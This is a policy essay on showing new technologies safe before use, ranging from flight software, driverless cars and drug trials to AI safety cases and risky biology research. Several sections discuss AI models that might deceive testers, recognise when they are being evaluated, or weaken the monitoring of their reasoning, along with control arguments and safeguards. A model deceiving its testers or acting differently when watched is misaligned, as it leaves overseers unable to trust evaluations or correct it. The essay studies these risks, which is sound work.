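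The one exception is a program that receives an input only once a month. If a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's method takes only 16 days. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing it this way saves no time.

### How aviation manages without proof

Engineers can make hardware failures very rare by duplicating components. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on either of two pumps, that each pump fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and that the pumps fail independently. The chance that both fail in the same hour is then one in ten billion, well below the target. The manufacturer can check each pump's failure rate with 300,000 hours of testing, which is feasible with a few dozen pumps, so it does not have to observe the aircraft for a billion hours.

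Duplicating software is less effective than duplicating hardware, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Some engineers proposed having separate teams write different versions, but the teams may misunderstand the same requirement or mishandle the same hard case. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 10,000 uses. If they fail independently, both will fail on the same use once in 100 million uses. If 1% of one version's failures also occur in the other, both will fail about once in a million. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring this overlap at such low rates would require the testing that the method was supposed to avoid.

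Regulators have dealt with the difficulty partly by specifying how companies must write and check software, rather than setting a numerical safety target for it. They require more thorough checks for more critical functions. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the one-in-a-billion requirement for airliners excluded software faults. It is hard to say how much safety any particular check adds. The authorities certified the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988 and relied on software to fly, but Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that a British regulator admitted the authorities could not fully verify that software.

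This was a reasonable decision, and the later record of such aircraft has been very good. The regulators could rely on design rules, duplicated hardware, experience with earlier aircraft, and a system for reporting faults and grounding a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining several kinds of evidence could justify more confidence than any one kind alone, though still not enough for the highest targets. In 1996 Strigini and Fenton still thought, in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, that very high dependability could not be soundly demonstrated before the software went into operation.

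Type certification is therefore better understood as an expert judgement based on long experience than as a proof. The 737 MAX shows that this judgement can fail when it rests on a false assumption. Experts have much less experience to draw on when nobody has operated that kind of machine before.

### Driverless cars

The table's figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. It is the distance driverless cars would have to travel to show only that they killed people no more often than human drivers did. Estimating their true death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before selling them, and that regulators would need other methods, as well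 as rules that could change with experience.

American regulators let the cars onto the road without such proof, and useful evidence followed. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than it would have expected from human drivers in the same areas.

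Waymo made this comparison itself, and estimating how often people would have crashed on the same streets takes some judgement, but the difference is too large for that to explain easily. However, 127 million miles is too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the upper limit under the rule of three would be 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure them sooner, and a car that rarely injures people presumably also rarely kills them. That inference is sensible for cars because minor and fatal crashes have many of the same causes.

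The mileage also combines many versions of the software, and a good record with last year's version is weaker evidence that this year's is safe. Strictly speaking, each update starts a new test, but nobody applies this rule literally because it would discourage companies from fixing faults.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally a good idea, but the car's designers had evidently not prepared for a person trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

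In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than RAND's comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. It is also harder to measure. Police do not keep separate crash figures for careful and competent drivers, so someone has to estimate how often they crash. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, which is sensible because much of the evidence about their safety will come only after they are in use.

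Regulators could take this approach because each crash did limited harm. Cruise's failure seriously injured one person, and California could take the cars off the road within weeks.

### Whether AI tests predict behaviour

AI companies test their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that these cannot give a regulator the assurance that a crash test gives. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, physics implies that it will also protect them at 30, since the forces are smaller. Drug trials work similarly, because doctors have reasons to expect people of similar weight to respond similarly to a dose. But for the large neural networks behind modern AI, nobody has a theory that connects the cases tested with those that come later.

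In one hypothetical example, a regulator tests whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. By chance, every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that has only learned to refuse sentences containing "help" passes with a perfect score, but it may then answer a child who asks for bomb-making instructions without using that word. Real models have learned equally odd shortcuts, such as answering yes to any question containing the phrase "Do you see a".

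Littlewood and Strigini had already made part of this argument about ordinary software. Testing a bridge with ten tonnes shows that it will also carry nine, but a program can handle the number ten correctly and still fail on nine. Programmers can at least read ordinary code to find out why it failed, whereas a neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

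Stanovsky and colleagues overstate the case when they say that a benchmark of any size may give a regulator no information about future behaviour. The rule of three applies even without a theory of how the toy works. If testers drew 30,000 requests at random from those children really make, and the toy handled all of them safely, they could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 similar requests. The toy in the example passes because the regulator wrote six requests instead of sampling real ones.

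Random sampling also has limits, though. One failure in 10,000 may be too many if a million children talk to the toy every day, because that could mean up to 100 dangerous answers daily. Children's requests will change as they get used to the toy, and a teenager trying to get a dangerous answer does not choose requests at random. For the most serious dangers from frontier AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, the person asking would be looking for the failure.

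Stanovsky and colleagues propose that a human should approve every decision by a deep learning system in high-risk uses. In low-risk uses, companies would have to describe how their systems can fail and warn users that these failures cannot be fully prevented. Human approval might suit a system that recommends bail decisions, where a judge has time to read the file. It is less suitable for an AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour, because the person approving them would soon stop looking closely.

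### What a convincing safety case would need

A safety case lets a developer combine tests with other evidence, much as aircraft manufacturers do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence would be its scores on hacking tasks, and the argument would explain why a model that fails those tasks would also fail at a real attack. The scores support the claim only if that argument is sound, though people often concentrate on the evidence.

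In aviation and nuclear power, engineers work from a detailed specification, and a component generally does the same thing each time. An AI developer trains a model and then finds out what it can do. A business that builds a product on another company's model may not control which version it is using, because the supplier can update the model without notice.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), arguments for the safety of frontier AI usually take one of three forms.

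- An inability argument holds that the model is not capable of causing the harm. Testers can support it by trying hard to get the model to do so and failing. It stops working once models become capable enough.
- A control argument holds that safeguards would stop the harm even if the model tried to cause it. Testers can play the part of a hostile model and see whether the safeguards catch them, though a very capable model might think of attacks that they did not.
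- An alignment argument holds that the model would not try. This is the hardest to support, since a model that wanted to deceive its testers might behave just as well during tests as one that did not.

A strong safety case would also have to state how much risk is acceptable, because the evidence has to be judged against some standard. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The researchers compared the frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, and they assessed what companies had written rather than what they did. Still, defining an acceptable risk does not require new science. A company that adopted the best commitment made by any of the 12 on each point would have scored 54% overall.

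### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is close to a safety case. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment tests.

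The company rates the conclusions of these four arguments only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion comes from combining them. Combining them is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. But if they all depend on Anthropic's ability to recognise misalignment when it looks for it, one gap in that ability could undermine all four, just as two separately written programs can both fail because their programmers misunderstood the same thing.

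Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They described the review as relatively lightweight because it drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

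This last doubt is the most damaging to a rule that requires proof of safety first, because a test that finds no danger is reassuring only if it would have detected danger that was there. METR's agreement that the risk was low is also likely to become outdated, since it rested largely on what the models could not do, and they are improving quickly.

METR had much more access to Anthropic's information for its next assessment, which was about AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that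 METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where the redactions mattered.

Confidential evidence can be enough for a regulator. Aircraft manufacturers give the FAA plenty of it, and the FAA compares it with published requirements. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent to those requirements. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. On this view, secrecy also slows the development of those methods, because other researchers cannot criticise the evidence.

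### Models that suspect a test

A learner driver who knows the examiner is watching will probably keep to the speed limit. Examiners accept this because they mainly want to know whether the learner can drive. The test is of little use for predicting whether the learner would speed when alone.

Alignment tests are meant to answer the second sort of question, but models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

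A model might consider whether it is being tested, dismiss the idea and carry on as it would have anyway, so the figure does not show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A more useful comparison is with how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so just as often while doing real work for customers, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real work, and its test results could still be a fair guide. If it rarely did so in real work, testers would have good reason to worry. Anthropic's report acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

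Developers can try to make tests more realistic, for instance by copying real tasks. They can also monitor models in use, often by having another AI read a model's actions and written reasoning. Monitoring would help make up for weak tests, as fault reports do in aviation. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than expected.

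### Whether mathematics could provide a guarantee

A proof could in principle cover every case, including the ones nobody tested. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will have only those effects. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

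The main doubt about this plan used to be how much work it would take to write the proofs. That objection is now much weaker, because in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A separate program, much simpler than the AI, could check some of these proofs line by line, so it now matters little whether anyone trusts the AI that wrote those proofs.

Proving things about a large neural network is still difficult. Stanovsky and colleagues note that even checking that a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. An engineer who needed capital letters would instead pass the model's output through a few lines of code that capitalise the first letter, and prove that those lines work. Johnson and Butler similarly recommended designing aircraft systems from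 the start so that engineers can verify them, with few parts whose interactions matter.

Proving that software is correct could be valuable for containing AI. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. A developer who ran a model inside software of this kind would have strong grounds for believing that the model could not read files without permission. The proof holds only if the hardware works as described, and it does not cover cases where an engineer gives the model a password.

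The harder problem is stating what "safe" means. Mathematicians agreed on what most famous theorems stated before anyone proved them, but nobody has a comparable statement for "this model will not manipulate the people who use it". Defining manipulation as making false statements would not be enough, because people often manipulate each other with true ones. Even for the parcel drone, a proof that it never falls would depend on a model of the wind, the batteries and the birds. If the model leaves out birds, the proof does not rule out a fall when one hits a propeller.

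Mathematical guarantees therefore seem most promising for narrow properties of software, such as which files a program can open. They may eventually make control arguments much stronger. But there is not yet a way to prove mathematically that a general-purpose model will behave well among people. Such a proof would need a definition of "behaving well", which faster theorem-proving will not by itself supply.

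### Who should lose when the evidence is missing

If nobody can show whether an activity is safe, any rule about proof will still favour somebody. A rule that requires proof of safety first prevents the developer from starting, while a rule that lets the government intervene only once it can show danger leaves the risk with the people exposed to the activity.

Refusing permission because safety is unproven can lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated that allowing driverless cars when they were only 10% safer than the average human driver would, in most of their scenarios, save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Their argument assumes that the cars improve with use and that regulators know they are 10% safer. RAND had earlier calculated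 that establishing such a difference would take billions of miles of driving. Even so, a regulator who had insisted on 275 million miles without a death before allowing any driverless service would probably still be waiting, and would not have the evidence on injuries.

A rule that decides against the public when evidence is uncertain can also cause harm. Workers remained exposed to benzene under the existing limit while OSHA gathered evidence for a stricter one. They had not chosen that rule or created the uncertainty. A developer, by contrast, usually knows more about its product than anyone else and can pay for research.

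The choice between these rules should depend heavily on how much harm a single failure could do. Suppose the drone firm has made 3,000 flights over farmland without a fall and wants to make another 1,000 over a suburb. If the suburb is no harder to fly over, the firm's record suggests about one fall at most. If a fall would break a greenhouse, the firm can pay for the damage, and the regulator can let it proceed and extend its permission as the record grows. But no sensible regulator would allow the flights if a fall could destroy the suburb, because the risk of a fall could still be up to one in 1,000 on every flight.

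It is reasonable to let an activity begin on incomplete evidence, with monitoring and compensation, when its possible harms are small, visible and reversible. Some people will be hurt by products that a stricter rule would have blocked. If the possible harms are enormous and permanent, the developer should not be allowed to begin on incomplete evidence. Society may then go without something safe, perhaps for decades, and will never learn how much it gave up.

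Regulators also need to ask why the evidence is missing. Nobody could have produced three billion hours of flight data for the A320, so it would have been unfair to hold that against Airbus. But a company that withholds relevant evidence from the regulator, or has never stated how much risk it considers acceptable, can fix the problem with modest effort. A rule that penalizes these failures is therefore much easier to defend than one that penalizes companies for lacking a proof nobody knows how to write.

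## How law treats research that is not yet safe

A company that cannot yet show its product is safe usually has to do more research. If people may study only what is already safe, unsafe things may never become safe. But the research can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, since a test flight can crash and a laboratory can release the virus it is studying.

Legislators and regulators usually handle research that is not yet safe through a research exemption, which lets people study an activity under set limits before it meets the standard for general use. A learner's permit is a familiar example. The limits vary widely. Engineers may fly an unproven aircraft over a desert, whereas a group of prominent biologists thinks nobody should make a mirror-image bacterium in any laboratory.

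### Test flights over empty country

A manufacturer has to fly a new airliner to get it approved, and needs that approval before putting it into ordinary service. The FAA issues experimental certificates to allow these earlier flights. eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* lists the permitted purposes, which include testing new designs, showing that an aircraft meets the regulations, and training the applicant's crews. According to the FAA's *Special Airworthiness Certificates*, a research flight may only help determine whether an idea deserves further work.

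An applicant for an FAA research certificate does not have to meet the ordinary safety standard first. It must state the purpose of the experiment, roughly how many hours or flights it will take, and where they will take place, along with any other information the FAA needs to protect the public. The certificate lasts at most three years before it needs renewal.

The operating limits mostly protect people who have nothing to do with the experiment. eCFR's *Flight test areas* allows test flights only over open water or sparsely populated areas, and only where there is little air traffic. CustomsMobile's *Aircraft having experimental certificates* reproduces further limits as they stood in May 2025. An experimental aircraft had to stay in an area chosen by the FAA until its operator had shown that it was controllable and had no hazardous characteristics. Unless the FAA agreed otherwise, it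 could fly only by day and had to keep away from densely populated areas. It could not be used as an airliner, and the operator had to tell everyone on board that it was experimental.

These limits make a crash less likely to kill someone on the ground, though they do not make a crash much less likely. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during take-off tests at Roswell, New Mexico, killing both pilots and two engineers. Investigators found that Gulfstream had misjudged the angle at which the wing would stall near the ground, and so had set the take-off speeds too low. The company raised them before the FAA certified the jet in 2012, so no customer flew it at the wrong speeds.

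Some permissions also depend on experience. A manufacturer that wants to use an experimental aircraft for sales demonstrations must normally have flown it for at least 50 hours, or five hours if it is a modified version of a certified type.

### How drug trials limit the damage

Drug companies cannot move their experiments to unpopulated areas, because someone has to take the drug. The modern American system of drug regulation dates largely from 1962, when Congress tightened the law after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries.

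A company must now send the FDA its laboratory and animal results, along with a plan for the first human trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the volunteers must give informed consent. The first phase usually involves 20 to 80 people, who are often healthy. The second involves up to a few hundred patients, and the third several hundred to several thousand. The FDA can halt the trials at any point if it thinks the volunteers face an unreasonable risk.

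Nobody knows yet whether the drug is safe, so the ethics board asks whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the likely benefits and the value of what the researchers will learn. This is why doctors may give a very toxic experimental drug to people with advanced cancer but not to healthy students.

Testing a drug in phases means that a company exposes large numbers of people only after a smaller trial has made the common dangers unlikely. Suppose a drug seriously injures one person in five. If the company went straight to a trial with 3,000 patients, the drug could injure 600 of them. In a trial with 30 volunteers, it would injure about six, and the chance that it would injure nobody, leaving the danger undetected, would be 0.8^30, or about one in 800. If the drug injures only one person in 1,000, the small trial will probably miss the danger, but by the rule of three a later trial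 with 3,000 patients will probably reveal it.

This works only if researchers stop in time. In March 2006, a team at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that had not harmed monkeys. All six men suffered organ failure but survived. If the team had waited a day after treating the first man, it would probably have injured only him. European regulators have since advised researchers to leave a gap between the first volunteers.

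The trial prevented a wider disaster, because the company never gave the drug to thousands of patients. But it showed that animal tests can badly underestimate the danger to people, even with a large margin for error.

### A fast reactor near Detroit

The American government allowed a company to build Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor near Detroit, before anyone knew whether it could run safely. Unlike test pilots and drug volunteers, who agree to take part, the people of Detroit had no choice.

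In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group headed by Walker Cisler of the electricity company Detroit Edison, applied to build the Fermi 1 reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo. Fermi 1 would be a fast breeder, which would produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

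The decision belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Much of what it knew about fast breeders came from EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho. *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, describes how EBR-I partly melted in November 1955 during an experiment that scientists knew might melt the core. Because of a misunderstanding, the operator began a slow shutdown, and the damage occurred within two seconds. EBR-I had produced less than two megawatts of electricity, and Fermi 1 was supposed to produce 100.

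On 6 June 1956 the AEC's safety advisers wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. They doubted that enough research would be finished by the planned opening around 1960. They wanted the AEC to put more effort into EBR-II, a larger experimental reactor that could supply some of the missing experience.

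One adviser, the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, was fairly confident that experiments could answer the questions people already knew to ask, but he worried more about the ones they didn't know to ask. He wrote that new technologies nearly always brought "serious surprises", often in details that looked trivial, and that the main purpose of a prototype was to reduce the number of such surprises. Some of his colleagues wanted a prototype at a remote site regardless of the experimental results.

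The AEC nevertheless approved construction that August by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit at this stage, but he thought the problems would very probably be solved and that waiting might delay an important programme. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told a congressional committee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC had tried to keep the advisers' letter confidential, but Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted against the permit, had read its conclusions to the same committee.

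### Building first and proving safety later

The permit was the first of two steps in licensing the reactor. To start building, the company only had to give the AEC reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could operate safely at the site. The AEC would then have to make a definite finding that the finished design was safe before the company could run the reactor. Three trade unions challenged the permit, arguing that the AEC had to make that finding before construction began, and an appeals court agreed.

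The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote that reactor technology was changing quickly, and that engineers might solve problems that then seemed insuperable "perhaps in the very process of construction itself". The company was building at its own risk and might never receive an operating licence. If it did receive one, it would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing before each one.

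Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not believe the second step would be a real test. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency would want to be responsible for an expensive plant that could not be used. He called the AEC's reading of the law a light-hearted approach to a dangerous process.

Before the reactor started, further research and experience resolved the problems that the advisers had identified. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards withdrew its earlier reservations. Scientists had run two new cores in EBR-I, and fast reactors in Scotland and the Soviet Union had provided more experience. The committee approved operation at up to one megawatt of heat, half a per cent of the eventual limit for the first core. Fermi 1 began a chain reaction in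 August 1963 and received its licence for higher power in December 1965.

On 5 October 1966, a safety feature added late in the reactor's design caused two fuel assemblies to partly melt, the sort of surprise Brooks had feared. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that engineers had added metal guides to spread out molten fuel so that it would not collect at the bottom of the reactor and restart the chain reaction. They covered the guides with thin sheets of zirconium to protect them from the heat. Two of the sheets came loose, and the sodium coolant carried them up against the core, where they blocked its flow.

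The operators noticed unusually high temperatures in June, and higher ones in August, but suspected faulty instruments. They moved some of the fuel to check, then restarted the reactor. It had reached about 15% power when radiation alarms went off and they shut it down. NRC's *Fermi* reports no abnormal release to the environment. Finding the cause, cleaning up and restarting took three years and nine months, and in November 1972 the company decided to close the plant permanently. The Los Angeles Times' *50 years after ‘we almost lost Detroit,’ America’s nuclear power industry faces* (2016) treats the late addition of the guides as a sign of how haphazard the engineering could be.

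Raising the power in steps probably helped, because a blockage at full power could have melted more fuel. But the lack of a serious release does not show that the site was a sensible choice. A full copy of the reactor in the Idaho desert might have revealed the loose sheets without endangering a city. EBR-II alone probably would not have revealed them, because the fault was in a detail of Fermi 1's design.

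Douglas's fear about momentum is harder to assess. The advisers changed their minds because of new research, not because the company had finished building. But the research went well, so nobody found out whether the AEC would have refused a licence if it had gone badly. California's later moratorium on new reactors avoided a similar risk over nuclear waste by requiring an approved disposal method before construction.

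### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists were more cautious in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

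In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. No law required scientists to comply, but they seem to have done so.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. They recommended that scientists keep deferring the most dangerous experiments, such as those using DNA from highly infectious organisms.

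The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice on an open bench to a sealed building with its own air supply. Scientists could also use biological containment by working with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For one grade of weakened bacteria, the NIH wanted no more than about one cell in 100 million to be able to preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss produced a strain that needed nutrients it could not get in the human gut.

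The two barriers protected against different failures. If a technician spilled a flask and carried some of the bacteria home, the sealed room would no longer help, but the bacteria would still probably die. Having both made a serious accident much less likely, provided that nothing defeated both at once.

The guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH money, though many companies followed them voluntarily. Local politicians sometimes wanted stricter controls. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, until a panel of residents recommended letting them proceed with extra safeguards.

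Researchers then tested some of the original fears in a high-security laboratory by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, until most experiments needed no special approval. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

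The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s is probably the best example of a pause that worked. Berg and his colleagues named the experiments that worried them and proposed a meeting where scientists could decide what to do next. But the participants at Asilomar were mostly judging their own field, and they largely set aside deliberate misuse. The fears also turned out to be exaggerated, so we cannot tell from this case how well the precautions would have worked against a real danger.

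### Viruses that might escape

Containment is less reassuring when one infected technician could start an epidemic. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. They started with H5N1, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Supporters said the work would show health officials which mutations to watch for, while critics thought an accident could cause a pandemic.

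Viruses have escaped from laboratories with very different results. In 2004, SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died. Health officials traced their contacts and stopped the outbreak. In 1977, a strain of H1N1 flu that had disappeared about 20 years earlier came back almost unchanged and spread around the world. Virologists generally think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

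Experts disagreed widely about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Given how many people a pandemic might kill, they estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per year of work. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, a pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

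Fouchier's figure is difficult to believe. Even if the precautions are as good as he thought, the chance that staff fail to follow them, or that the calculation has missed something, must be much greater than one in 33 billion per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on accident records from laboratories that may have been less careful than his, so their estimate could be too high. But even a toll a hundred times smaller than their middle range would be large for one laboratory, so the estimate did not have to be very accurate to justify concern.

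In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. That summer, federal laboratories had mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review such proposals individually. To get funding, researchers had to show that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the same question equally well.

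In 2024 the government announced a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump replaced it before it started. His order of 5 May 2025 paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (work that could make a pathogen more harmful) until officials wrote a new policy. It also ended funding for such work in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the deadline that September.

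In the meantime the NIH told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Part of the difficulty is defining dangerous research. A broad enough definition can cover work on airborne bird flu and also on drug-resistant bacteria, which researchers often study to find treatments. The narrower 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, which made it easier to apply but left out other pathogens that might be just as dangerous.

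A limit on funding is also weaker than a ban, because a private company can carry on with its own money and a foreign laboratory can find another sponsor. To address this gap, the 2025 order directed officials to propose a way of covering research that the government does not fund.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains only right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms throughout. It might therefore escape the viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check, as well as immune systems, which recognise molecules partly by their shape.

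On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the group included two Nobel laureates and supported its warning with a 299-page technical report. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could spread uncontrollably and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They thought that creating them was probably at least a decade away.

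This request was unusual because it came before anyone had anything dangerous to contain. Some of the signatories had worked towards creating mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they do not believe anyone is still trying to create mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have refused to pay for such work. One is the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, according to ECOticias, which also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

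Research that could lead to mirror bacteria has continued. In February 2026, WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* described early work towards them and identified mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible precursors. The next month, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Both could be right even if, as some scientists think, nobody is now pursuing mirror bacteria. Chemists can make mirror molecules for other purposes, and biologists trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch may develop methods that would also work for a mirror one.

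Scientists disagree less about whether to create a living mirror cell than about how far before that point to stop. Mirror proteins tend to last longer in the body than ordinary ones and are less likely to provoke an immune reaction, so they could be useful as drugs. They cannot reproduce, so banning all of them would give up possible medicines for little gain in safety. A mirror ribosome, the machine that a cell uses to build proteins, is a harder case because it could help chemists make drugs in bulk but would also be an important part of a living mirror cell. The US National Academies held a workshop on how to govern such milestones.

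So far the restraint depends heavily on scientists and funders. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the American government start work on legislation and treaties now, because they take a long time. It recommends treating countermeasures as a limited fallback. This seems right if the danger is as great as the 38 scientists believe, since a treatment for people would do little for forests or fish. A field is also easier to restrict before companies and careers depend on it, as Douglas argued about reactors.

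### Why the answers differ

Four questions explain most of the differences between these cases.

| Research | Can people contain and reverse a failure? | Do small versions teach about large ones? | Have those at risk consented? | Can people study safety without making the dangerous thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental aircraft | Mostly | Yes | The crew have | Partly, in simulators and wind tunnels |
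| New drugs | Usually, if they stop early | Mostly | Yes | Partly, in animals |
| Fermi 1 | Only if the containment holds | Partly | No | Partly, in small reactors |
| Recombinant DNA | Probably | Yes | Only laboratory staff | Yes, with weakened bacteria |
| Enhanced viruses | Doubtful | Not much | Only laboratory staff | Often, with safer strains |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably not | Not for a living cell | No | Largely, with mirror molecules |

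How strictly regulators treat risky research appears to depend most on whether a failure can be contained. They permit test flights and drug trials, knowing that some will go wrong, because the harm from a crash or a bad reaction doesn't spread. They are much stricter when it can. Reversibility matters separately, because the deaths from an epidemic are permanent even if health officials eventually contain it.

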